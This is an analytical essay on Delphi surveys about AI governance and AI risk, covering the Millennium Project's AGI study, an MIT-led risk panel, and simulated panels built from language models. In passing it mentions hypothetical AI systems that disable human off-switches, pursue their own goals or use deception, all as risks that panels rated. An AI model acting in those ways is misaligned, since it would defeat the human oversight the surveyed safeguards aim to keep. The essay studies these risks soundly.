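In a conventional Delphi study, everyone sees the same summary after each round, whereas in a real-time study the summary depends on who has already answered. Suppose equal numbers of engineers and diplomats rate a proposed AGI treaty from 1 to 10, with the engineers privately favouring 8 and the diplomats 4. Suppose also that whichever group answers second moves its ratings a quarter of the way towards the average on the screen.

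| Order | Engineers | Diplomats | Final mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers answer first | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Diplomats answer first | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| All answer before any feedback, then revise | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

If x is the private view of the group that arrives first and y that of the group that arrives second, the final mean is

(x + 0.75y + 0.25x) / 2 = 0.625x + 0.375y

The early group therefore has 62.5 per cent of the influence with only half the members. The effect shrinks if the early group returns and its members also move a quarter of the way to the displayed average. The two possible results are then about 6.3 and 5.7.

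The spread of the answers would not reveal any of this, because the two groups end up three points apart in every row of the table. If the platform shows the average from the start, a record of revisions would not show it either. The diplomats who arrive second enter a 5 as their first answer, so nobody can see that they would otherwise have chosen 4.

The same thing happens when panellists arrive one at a time. If ten panellists each move a quarter of the way to the average they see, the first person's view makes up 19 per cent of the final average and the last person's 7.5 per cent. In *Anchoring in Deliberations*, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018) found a similar effect in a mathematical model of spoken discussion, where the first speaker had a disproportionate influence on the outcome even when group members were fairly rational and had no personal biases. However, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad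 found no established evidence of this effect in real groups, and panellists who ignore the displayed average would not produce it.

Some platforms let the facilitator limit the influence of the first people to answer. Steiner (2026), in *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*, describes Durvey, a platform he helped develop, which can hide the results until a set number of people have answered. It can also stop people from revising until everyone has responded, which is close to using rounds. The facilitator can also start the study with answers from a small test panel, so that nobody sees an empty screen. But the test panel then has the influence that the first participants would have had, so it should not consist only of engineers.

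### Comparisons with conventional Delphi

An early application was a Millennium Project study of energy scenarios. In *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study*, Gordon (2007) judged that the study produced information as rich as the slower conventional method would have. This is encouraging, but Gordon was assessing a method he had invented.

Gnatzy, Warth and colleagues (2011), in *Validating an innovative real-time Delphi approach*, compared data from conventional and real-time studies more systematically, looking separately for effects of the starting conditions, the feedback and the way panellists revise their answers. They found no significant differences between the two formats and concluded that the change of procedure had not affected the final results. They also credit the real-time format with greater efficiency and lower dropout.

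Gnatzy and colleagues' conclusion applies best to platforms like their own, which hide feedback until panellists have answered once so that earlier responses don't influence their first answers. A platform that shows all feedback from the start might well produce different results. Comparing formats also cannot show whether either one is accurate. Lower dropout is partly a matter of definition, since a study without rounds has no dropout between rounds.

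### The Millennium Project's survey on AGI

The best-known use of real-time Delphi on AGI comes from the Millennium Project, a non-profit think tank in Washington that Gordon co-founded. It has more than 70 "Nodes", groups of people and institutions around the world. *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports the second part of its three-part study. The Millennium Project defined AGI as general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems roughly as well as people or better.

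The first part consisted of interviews on 22 questions with 55 AGI experts and leaders from the United States, China, the European Union, Russia, the United Kingdom and Canada. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, paid for this part, according to The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026). Staff used the answers to draft 41 requirements for governing AGI and five models of global governance.

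For the second part, the Nodes recruited a broader panel to judge these proposals in a real-time Delphi study from 15 November to 31 December 2023. It attracted 338 sign-ins from 65 countries, and 229 people answered at least one question. The project team believed that those who signed in without answering still learned something by reading the proposals.

The Millennium Project argues for a broad panel partly because politicians, diplomats, international lawyers and ethicists will have to help build any global system, and so should help design it. Its *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* predicts that governance will fail if only a small circle of experts and powerful states designs it, and presents wide participation as a safeguard against an extreme concentration of power. Besides Delphi studies, the project uses Polis, an online system in which large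 numbers of people agree or disagree with short statements, and discussions run by its Nodes.

This is a good argument about who should have a say on policy questions, such as whether a UN agency should be able to cut off an offender's electricity. Turoff would have said that such questions have no experts. The argument is weaker for technical questions, such as whether software inside an AGI could audit it continuously, because a diplomat's rating adds little there. The panel was also uneven, despite the number of countries represented. About 39 per cent of its members came from Europe, 22 per cent from North America and 3 per cent from Africa, and 76 per cent of those who stated their gender were men.

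### How much support the proposals had

Between 179 and 190 panellists rated how effective each of the five governance models would be. The table gives percentages and averages calculated from the published counts, scoring "very low" as 1 and "very high" as 5.

| Model | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and other groups, assisted by narrow AI systems | 50% | 30% | 20% | 3.4 |
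| A UN AGI agency that shares functions with existing UN and trade bodies | 46% | 29% | 24% | 3.3 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 30% | 25% | 3.3 |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 23% | 36% | 3.1 |
| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for AGI and narrow AI | 41% | 33% | 26% | 3.2 |

The Millennium Project reports support of 51 and 47 per cent for the top two because it added percentages it had already rounded. By either calculation, only about half the people who rated the favourite supported it, and it led the last-placed model by nine or ten points. The order also depends on the measure, as the plan for supervised chip centres comes fourth by support but last by average because it had the most opponents. Three of the five models would still meet the common consensus rule of an interquartile range of 1 or less, with the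 middle half of the answers at "50/50" or "high".

The decentralised model, which several commenters valued as a way to avoid central control, was rated about as highly as the UN agency. Some panellists may have rated both highly, or the panel may have split into two camps, each favouring one model. The published totals do not show which happened, but a table of how supporters of one model rated the other would.

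According to the project, most of the panel agreed that governance must be both global and national, and must involve businesses, academics and other groups as well as governments. The project did not ask panellists about this directly. Four of the six sets of requirements assumed there would be a UN agency, so panellists who opposed one could object only by giving low ratings or writing comments. One wrote that private competition was preferable to public regulation, and another that few people would take the UN seriously.

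### Ranking by nines and tens

The project ranked the 41 requirements by the share of panellists who rated them 9 or 10. The highest share, 75 per cent, went to a rule that an AGI must not disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention. Slightly fewer panellists gave a 9 or 10 to rules that an AGI must identify itself as AI (74 per cent) and must not let unauthorised people or machines operate or change it (73 per cent). Continuous auditing through software built into every AGI received only 29 per cent.

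This measure treats all ratings below 9 the same. Suppose 50 of 100 panellists rate an audit rule 10 and the other 50 rate it 1, while all 100 rate a labelling rule 8. The audit rule scores 50 per cent and the labelling rule scores zero, although the audit rule's average is 5.5 and the labelling rule's is 8. A low share may therefore mean strong opposition or mild approval. The project published full distributions for the governance models, but not for the requirements.

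The study also did not publish how many people rated each requirement. It collected 2,109 answers, 920 of them about the five governance models. If every rating of a requirement counted as an answer, the remaining 1,189 would average only 29 per requirement. More likely, the project counted each set of seven requirements as one answer, but it should have reported how it counted them.

Some panellists' comments show that similar scores had different meanings. One panellist thought two rules were sound but gave them only 8, doubting that the UN could implement them. Another comment attributed a 10 for monitoring early signs of superintelligence mostly to the hope that a high score would encourage discussion, which is closer to advocacy than to judgment. Separate ratings for desirability and feasibility, as in a Policy Delphi, would have made such answers easier to interpret.

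The ratings also had little effect on what went into the summary of recommendations. Its list for the UN begins with learning from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, the requirement with the lowest share, 28 per cent. The list for developers includes continuous auditing and a "compassionate capability", each with 29 per cent. The project fairly describes these as proposals to consider, but a minister who read only the summary could easily take them for the panel's firm advice.

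### What the comments reveal

The comments show the disputes more clearly than the percentages do. Several panellists doubted that a developer could prove an AGI safe, although 57 per cent gave the requirement to do so a 9 or 10. One wanted to begin with clear prohibitions, such as a ban on self-replication, and require formal proof that a system obeyed them. Another called provable AGI a fantasy, arguing that nobody can judge the inside of a mind from the outside.

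Off-switches, the most popular safeguard, also drew objections. Switching off an AGI might interrupt health services it was running, and criminals might use the switch to attack it. One panellist suggested switching off separate modules instead of the whole system. Critics of supervised chip centres argued that countries outside the treaty could build unregulated AGI, and that the centres would attract hackers. Others thought existing institutions offered better models for governing AGI than a new design. They proposed aviation, where countries license and inspect but coordinate internationally, or medicines, where producers must test products before selling them.

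These comments also suggest that panellists read one another's responses. One wrote that superintelligence might emerge by stealth, and another replied that this was why the world needed to monitor early signs of it. A third cited other panellists' doubts about finding impartial regulators. But the comments appear without the writers' ratings or professions, so readers can't see whether an argument changed anyone's score or whether engineers and diplomats disagreed about it.

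The report does not break down the ratings by discipline. An appendix lists participants with their affiliations, but many are identified only as consultants or by a city, and the list does not link anyone to their answers. At least six of those listed were affiliated with the Millennium Project, including Gordon and its chief executive, Jerome Glenn. Their views may have been useful, but an organisation that drafts proposals should report its own people's ratings separately.

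The project also does not report how many panellists returned, how many changed a rating and in which direction, or whether they could see the group's ratings before giving their own. The final figures could be almost the same as the first answers, or early respondents could have influenced later ones enough to shift the figures by a point. Because the panel included both diplomats and AI researchers, first and last ratings by profession would have been among the study's most valuable results, and the platform's database may already have held most of the data.

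### From the survey to the UN

Glenn (2025) turned the study's interviews and survey into a book, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. Its publisher names Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates among the 55 experts and leaders, and says that the book draws on 300 AGI experts. "AGI experts" is a loose description, because the panel deliberately included diplomats, lawyers and philosophers.

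The Millennium Project also credits the study with leading to a High-Level Expert Panel on AGI. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents, asked Glenn to form and chair the panel. Its members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Lan Xue of China, and Jaan Tallinn of Estonia, all serving in their personal capacities.

The expert panel and the Delphi study overlapped. Glenn ran the study, took part in the survey and chaired the panel. Russell was one of the 55 interviewees, is listed as a survey participant and sat on the panel. Agreement between the panel and the study would therefore do little to confirm the survey's results. The overlap has a practical advantage, though, because people who had read the objections in the survey could raise them in the UN discussion.

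The Millennium Project (2026) released the combined results on 15 August 2026 in a 169-page report. The report also presents five scenarios for AGI governance up to 2035, ranging from success to failure. Glenn wrote one, and Mariana Todorova, a Bulgarian member of the UN expert panel, wrote another. On its web page, the project now describes the Delphi study as a survey of 335 people. Only 229 of them answered any questions, so the larger figure is a better measure of interest in the proposals than of support for them.

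### AGI and social coherence

The Millennium Project is running another real-time Delphi study, on how to make AGI more likely to strengthen social coherence than to weaken it by 2035. It uses "coherence" to mean enough of a common narrative for people to feel they belong to the same humanity, without having to be alike. On 4 December, Di Berardo (2026) announced in *Deadline extended* that the study would stay open until 31 December 2026. New panellists can still join, and earlier ones can return to read the latest answers and revise their own.

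The results will feed into scenarios for national workshops run by the project's Nodes. Workshop participants will recommend strategies, and further real-time Delphi studies will then assess how effective those strategies might be. This sequence lets people outside the original panel propose something new, which the 2023 survey allowed mainly through comments. But any bias in the first panel could carry over into the scenarios and affect what workshop participants discuss.

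The invitation covers futurists, AGI researchers, philosophers, anthropologists, sociologists and psychologists, groups that may well disagree about what holds a society together. Applicants have to send Glenn a paragraph about their work, so the project could sort them by field with almost no extra effort. It could then publish each field's first and last ratings and the dates people answered.

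## Delphi studies of AI risks and AI progress

The Millennium Project asked its panel how the world should govern AGI. Saeri and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked a panel of similar size how much harm AI was likely to do by 2030. They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and gave them a list of 24 risks, from leaks of private data to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

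The study had three conventional rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. In the later rounds, panellists saw bar charts of the group's answers, one another's comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. Each panellist rated only the risks they said they knew about, on average about eight of the 24. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

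### Spreading 100 points over five levels of harm

For each risk, panellists spread 100 percentage points over negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic harm, once for each of two scenarios. The first, "business as usual", assumed that organisations and governments would take no new measures against AI risks. The second assumed that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

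The researchers counted harm as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm they considered comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state.

If p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities a panellist gives to the five levels, the mean severity is

1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

Two invented panellists show what this average leaves out.

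| Panellist | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0% | 0% | 55% | 40% | 5% | 3.5 |
| Lawyer | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 3.5 |

The lawyer and the engineer have the same mean severity, but the lawyer thinks a catastrophe is six times as likely as the engineer does. The next table gives the study's results for the five risks with the highest mean severity. "Dangerous capabilities" are skills such as deception or weapons design that could lead to mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing to release AI before it is safe.

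| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

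The intervals show how much the averages might vary with a different set of similar experts, not how far the averages might be from the truth.

Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10 per cent for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. No risk fell below 5 per cent. The last two listed were not among the most severe risks to begin with, so panellists may have thought that cheap measures would do little about them. But the study did not specify the measures, so panellists may have imagined quite different ones.

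Panellists also judged who was exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. They gave most of the responsibility to companies that develop general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### How to read a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe

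A loss of $100 billion is a much lower bar for "catastrophe" than a million deaths, which most readers will probably associate with the word. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing. Another wrote that AI-enabled financial scams already exceeded the threshold, which this person took to be $20 billion a year. That is $100 billion spread over five years, but the published scale does not specify whether to add up losses over the period or count only single events.

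The scale also had a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Six experts who tested the survey thought the original $10 billion threshold for the level above "severe" was too low, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion, but they left "severe" ending at $10 billion. One panellist asked which level to choose for losses in between. Separate questions about deaths and money would have been more useful, because nobody can tell how much of the 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks refers to mass death and how much to expensive computer crime.

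It would also be a mistake to add up the 18 risks. If each had exactly a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85 per cent

The risks are not independent. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between companies could make either more likely. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts about the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high. They also describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, and the 10 per cent line as a convenient reference level. A small change to the scale could move some risks across that line.

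Risks are hard to compare because panellists rated only those they knew about, so a different group rated each one. The 34 people who rated environmental harm and the 120 who rated dangerous capabilities gave almost the same chance of catastrophe with mitigations. The two risks may be equally serious, or one group may be more pessimistic in general, which would hide a difference between the risks. Comparing only the answers of people who rated both risks would help to show which explanation is right.

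One question went to all panellists, who could name up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but only 27 per cent named it. If everyone had picked three at random, about 12.5 per cent would have chosen each risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity. People who don't specialise in overreliance may be more worried about it than those who do, or the severity scale may not measure what worries panellists about it.

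The study's public summary is less careful than the paper. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists three implications that "experts point to", including that voluntary action by developers needs rules and enforcement. These implications may be sensible, but they are the researchers' own, because the survey did not ask panellists which measures would work or which ones governments should adopt.

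### Who answered

Panellists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and through referrals, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other panellists came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may worry more about AI than other experts do, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in.

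Of the 227 panellists who gave their type of employer, 45 per cent worked at universities and another 24 per cent at other research organisations. Twelve people worked in government and nine at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. The panel assigned most of the responsibility to these two groups, which together supplied about 9 per cent of its members. Outsiders may well be right about this, and company staff have an obvious motive to disagree, but staff would also know more about what a developer can prevent. With nine company staff spread over 24 risks, a separate median for them would mean little. Only two of the panellists who gave their region were from Africa.

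The study addresses one of Sackman's old complaints, since many panellists put their names to it. Many of the paper's 188 authors took part as experts, and the acknowledgements list dozens of others by name. Their individual answers remain confidential. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design, and two of its employees are among the authors. According to the paper, the bank did not influence the analysis.

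### Whether panellists changed their answers

The paper does not compare the first round with the last or report how many ratings changed, so readers can't tell whether or why the panel converged. If the study's public data keep the rounds separate, readers could count the changes and check whether the ratings moved towards the median.

The final figures may also include ratings from people who never revised anything. The range of 34 to 163 raters per risk exactly matches the range of people who claimed expertise in each risk among all 272 panellists, even though 58 panellists did not complete every round. The questionnaire filled in people's earlier answers, so they may have left a rating unchanged without reconsidering it.

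The supplement prints comments from the second and third rounds, and in some of them panellists explain why they changed an answer. One had rated schools as minimally vulnerable to the risks of many AI systems interacting. After reading other comments, this panellist raised the rating to "highly vulnerable" because schools use many AI tools at once, hold sensitive records and often have weak computer support. Another raised the vulnerability of AI developers to false information after thinking about lawsuits and European fines. A third came to hold the companies that deploy AI primarily responsible for polluting the information people rely on, because other experts had pointed out that these companies choose what users see. All three gave a reason that someone else could check, as panellists should when they change an answer because they have learned something.

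Other panellists kept their ratings despite knowing they were in the minority. One still rated governments as minimally responsible for AI-enabled fraud, arguing that a regulator is no more responsible for fraud than a judge is for crime. A panellist who thought the group was underestimating the dangers of overreliance moved their rating further from the group's.

These comments show that some panellists weighed the arguments, but they don't show how many did, because the researchers chose excerpts that were clear, concrete and distinctive.

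### Facts, values and definitions

Panellists were most divided about moderate levels of vulnerability and responsibility. Saeri and colleagues regard the disagreement about vulnerability as largely factual, because better evidence could show who is exposed to which risks. They consider the disagreement about responsibility largely normative. For example, more data will not settle whether a company that rents out computing power should be held responsible for what its customers' AI systems do, because the answer depends on how much blame one attaches to distant causes.

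The distinction is useful, but many of the published disagreements were about what the question meant. Some panellists rated AI users as vulnerable to security attacks because users suffer the consequences. Another objected that attackers target developers and deployers, so users were not exposed in the sense that mattered. One panellist wrote that governments cannot be vulnerable to governance failure because they are the ones who fail. These panellists might agree on every fact about an attack and still give different ratings, so a clearer definition of vulnerability would do more to reduce their disagreement than better evidence.

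Panellists' disagreements about responsibility were also partly factual. The survey's definition of responsibility combined whether an actor ought to address the risk, whether it is able to, and whether it contributes to the harm. Only the first is purely a matter of values. One panellist argued that the majority misunderstood what developers of general-purpose AI could technically do to keep the information ecosystem clean, and that deployers had much more control. Three separate ratings would have shown how much of the disagreement was factual, but would have made the survey longer.

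Panellists' estimates of severity differed most in the probability assigned to catastrophe, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals. Part of this disagreement was probably about the pace of AI progress. One panellist expected that by 2030 models would reliably complete software tasks that take an engineer 40 to 80 hours, and would therefore be capable of sustained attacks on infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems that each do limited damage, and so gave extreme outcomes less probability. The researchers did not ask every panellist what AI would be able to do by 2030, so they could not separate those who expected more capable AI from those who expected the same AI to do more harm. Capability forecasts are also easier to check than severity estimates. By December 2026, for example, models could often finish software tasks that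 would take a skilled person a day or more.

Panellists disagreed most about the welfare of AI systems. One was more than 99.999 per cent sure that there was no risk, but thought that if AI could suffer, the harm might far exceed that of all factory farming. The severity scale had no category for harm to AI, so some panellists rated harm to humans instead. The researchers left this risk out of their main charts and advise against taking its low ratings as a sign that panellists thought it unimportant.

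### Comparison with forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for defined events, and the organisers score those they can check. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results came out in 2023, also had participants try to persuade one another. Its forecasters estimated a roughly 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction this century.

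Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for the probability of a catastrophe by 2030. Their panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5 per cent, more than 60 times the higher figure. But the tournaments defined a catastrophe much more strictly. One set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, compared with one million for the panel.

A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose that each time the death toll doubles, the chance of exceeding it halves. The chance of 800 million deaths is then one 800th of the chance of a million, and the panel's figure becomes

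21.5 / 800 ≈ 0.03 per cent

This is within the tournaments' range, so the definitions alone could explain the whole difference. But they may not, because nobody knows how quickly the probability falls as the toll rises, and the panel's figure also includes purely financial catastrophes. The comparison therefore can't show whether the panel was alarmist or well calibrated.

The paper also describes its results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a weak test, since a forecast of 2 per cent would agree with one of 20 per cent. The platform question the paper cites also has different thresholds, of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion.

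Domain experts tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, who are chosen for their record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues preferred specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes detailed knowledge. That is a good reason to trust the panel's ranking more than its percentages. A future study could ask both groups the same questions with the same thresholds.

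### A survey without a second round

In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts about AI and world politics in 2035. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* mentions no feedback to respondents or opportunity for them to revise their answers. The respondents still agreed strongly on some points. More than 80 per cent expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5 per cent thought that domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with the technology. More than 70 per cent named a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change.

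The panellists in the European Policy Delphi also expected AI to outpace governments. Neither group revised its answers after seeing a median, so conforming to one cannot explain this agreement. The experts may still share a mistake, since they read much of the same commentary. But when separate answers already agree this closely, further rounds can't bring them much closer.

A second round would have been more useful on the question of how many actors would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, which split the respondents. Only a few actors were expected by 46 per cent, while 54 per cent expected dozens of states and other groups, and hardly anyone expected a number in between. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that one side expects progress to keep depending on ever larger and more expensive models, while the other expects breakthroughs that make advanced AI cheap. This explanation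 is plausible, but it comes from the Council rather than the respondents. In a Delphi study, the facilitator could have asked both sides for their reasons, circulated them and seen who changed their answers.

The result would have reversed if about 15 of the 350 people had switched sides. The percentages alone would have been poor feedback on a result this close.

### A forecast of 40 to 50 per cent unemployment

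*Brace for Impact* (Gerlich, 2024), a much smaller Delphi study from SBS Swiss Business School, reported a far more dramatic forecast, a 90 per cent probability that AI would push unemployment to between 40 and 50 per cent by 2040. Its panel had 30 senior specialists from organisations including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, the World Bank and the University of Cambridge.

In the first round, the specialists' answers to open questions yielded 1,947 factors that might shape the future. The research team condensed these into themes and scenarios. The panel assessed the scenarios in the second round and confirmed or adjusted its views in the third. Gerlich then ran a computer simulation that generated thousands of possible futures from probability distributions based partly on the experts' judgments. Running the simulation shows what these assumptions imply but doesn't make them more accurate.

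The unemployment forecast is very confident for one made 16 years ahead. It gives a 90 per cent chance to a band ten points wide, leaving 10 per cent for every other outcome, including unemployment of 5, 30 or 60 per cent. US unemployment reached about 25 per cent in the worst year of the Great Depression, and RAND's 1964 automation panel greatly overestimated job losses. Mass unemployment is a serious possibility because AI in 2040 will be far more capable than the machines of the 1970s, but that does not justify such a narrow range. The paper also does not say which countries the rate refers to.

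Gerlich's study also gives a 100 per cent chance that governments will fail to adapt their regulations to the speed of AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' survey, however, 5 per cent of respondents expected domestic institutions to keep up. A share of respondents is not a probability, but it shows that some experts disagree with Gerlich's forecast.

The meaning of some percentages is also unclear. The study gives a 90 per cent probability that medicine and technology will advance rapidly, a 60 per cent probability that this will improve healthcare, and a 54 per cent probability that it will widen inequalities in access. Since 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, the last figure looks like the product of the probabilities in a chain of events. Other figures may apply only if an earlier event happens, such as the 90 per cent probability that governments will be unable to manage the consequences of mass unemployment.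 If this figure assumes that mass unemployment has occurred, the chance of both is 81 per cent.

Gerlich's study and the one by Saeri and colleagues both had three rounds, but readers can check far more of the second. Saeri and colleagues published their severity scale, intervals around their averages, many comments and their data. Gerlich does not define consensus or report the spread of answers, how many participants dropped out, or how many of the 30 specialists worked on AI and how many on geopolitics. Technologists and political scientists may have reached the 90 per cent figure independently, or one group may have accepted the other's forecast. Gerlich's rules required all responses to be deleted after one year, so it is probably too late to find out which.

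## Language models as panellists and summarisers

A language model can answer a Delphi questionnaire in minutes, as often as the facilitator likes, and leave a record of every revision. Some researchers therefore use models to simulate the experts. Others keep human panellists and use models to gather evidence or summarise comments, as Saeri and colleagues did in their study of AI risks.

### A panel made from one model

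*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used simulated panellists to forecast the future of generative AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played every panellist and the facilitator. A program created a persona for each panellist by randomly drawing a nationality, an educational background, a type and field of experience, and a specialism. This persona, which the program added to the model's instructions, was the only difference between panellists.

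The researchers wrote the first open questions themselves. In each round, the panellists gave short answers, the simulated facilitator turned these into questions with answers from 1 to 5, and the panellists answered them. The facilitator then wrote new open questions based on the average ratings but ignored their spread, so it could not identify which questions had split the panel. The study stopped after five rounds whether or not the panellists agreed. The panellists got new questions each time instead of a chance to revise old answers, so the study would not count as a Delphi by Cuhls's test.

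The researchers ran the procedure 12 times, with 5 or 15 panellists and 5 or 15 questions. Geopolitical tension and international collaboration came up in all 12 runs, economic disparities in 11 and sustainability in 3. Many runs produced forecasts that countries would put self-sufficiency ahead of cooperation and that AI development would fragment. The tone was mostly positive, and neither existential risk nor the question of whether AI might become conscious came up in any run. The researchers attribute this partly to the constructive wording of the questions and partly to possible bias in the model.

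The researchers compared the runs only with one another, not with human experts or later events. In Sackman's terms, they tested reliability but not validity. A topic that appears in all 12 runs may be important, or it may just be common in the text the model learned from. That text ended in October 2023, more than a year before the runs.

### How many judgments twenty personas are worth

Personas drawn from one model share its gaps in knowledge. If the model has learned little about how long courts take to settle liability, its "lawyer" persona has no more information to draw on about this than its "roboticist" persona.

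*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) splits a model's error on an estimation question into a part that varies randomly from answer to answer and a part that recurs whenever the model answers that question. Averaging the model's answers cannot remove the recurring part. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Among 15 small models, the errors of two models typically had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, by measures that limit the influence of extreme cases.

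At a correlation of 0.6, the formula for the number of independent judgments gives

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.6) ≈ 1.6

If simulated panellists' errors have a correlation of 0.6, as found between different models, averaging twenty of their estimates reduces error less than averaging two independent ones. If each panellist is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, the average of the twenty is typically wrong by 7.9, compared with 2.2 for twenty independent panellists. The correlation may well be even higher between personas on a single model.

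Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but the comparison is unreliable because those figures come from other research, which may have measured errors differently. Spiro subtracted the outcome, 0 or 1, from each forecast. By that measure, two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

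Using models from several companies may make their errors a little more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer, but the study of small models found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. The 2025 paper also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, so newer models' mistakes may be smaller but no more independent.

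Models that share an error can also outvote a correct minority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, which could only be identified with the answer key. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so on about one question in seven, some model gave the right answer but was outvoted.

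### Simulated panels beside human ones

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used panels of human and simulated experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of how AI might increase the damage from cyberattacks. For one of these, on ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), they invited 43 experts. Nine took part in a two-round Delphi study, and each had to make 50 estimates. The researchers also used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, who supplied estimates across the risk models. One human expert checked these estimates for implausible values. The simulated experts answered only once because a second round had not significantly changed the quality of their estimates in early trials.

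The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human ones, but often gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. They were also less uncertain. The low figures matter because the risk model multiplies the quantities together. If a panel underestimates the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage per attack by 20 per cent each, its estimate of the total damage is about half the true figure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

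In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) compared simulated panels with human ones from three earlier studies. Fritz also co-wrote the ransomware study. Each simulated panel had five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all run on the same model, and another model instance acted as facilitator. In one of the earlier studies, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with the help of AI systems of varying ability.

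| Comparison on the malware question | Average difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human panel A and human panel B | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.1 and human panel A | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and human panel A | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.1 with varied personas and with uniform ones | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with varied personas and with uniform ones | 1.9 |

GPT-5.1 was closer to human panel A than human panel B was. But the two panels were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from panel B, and nobody knows which panel was right. The personas contributed little, since replacing the five specialists with five uniform "superforecasters" hardly changed the result (last two rows).

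Lorenz and Fritz also reran the ransomware questions, which took GPT-5.1 about 11 minutes and cost $11. Personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points in the first round and only 0.5 after feedback. The same persona on the two models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. A facilitator who saw only one model's panel would therefore find almost perfect agreement after feedback, even though switching to another company's model would change the answers about nine times as much as switching personas. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models.

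The models' numerical estimates also differed widely. When asked how many groups would carry out such attacks with the most capable AI, the human panel gave a median of 30, GPT-5.1 gave 27 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave 175. Murray and colleagues' simulated experts had tended to give lower figures than people, so facilitators can't correct simulated panels by always adjusting them in the same direction.

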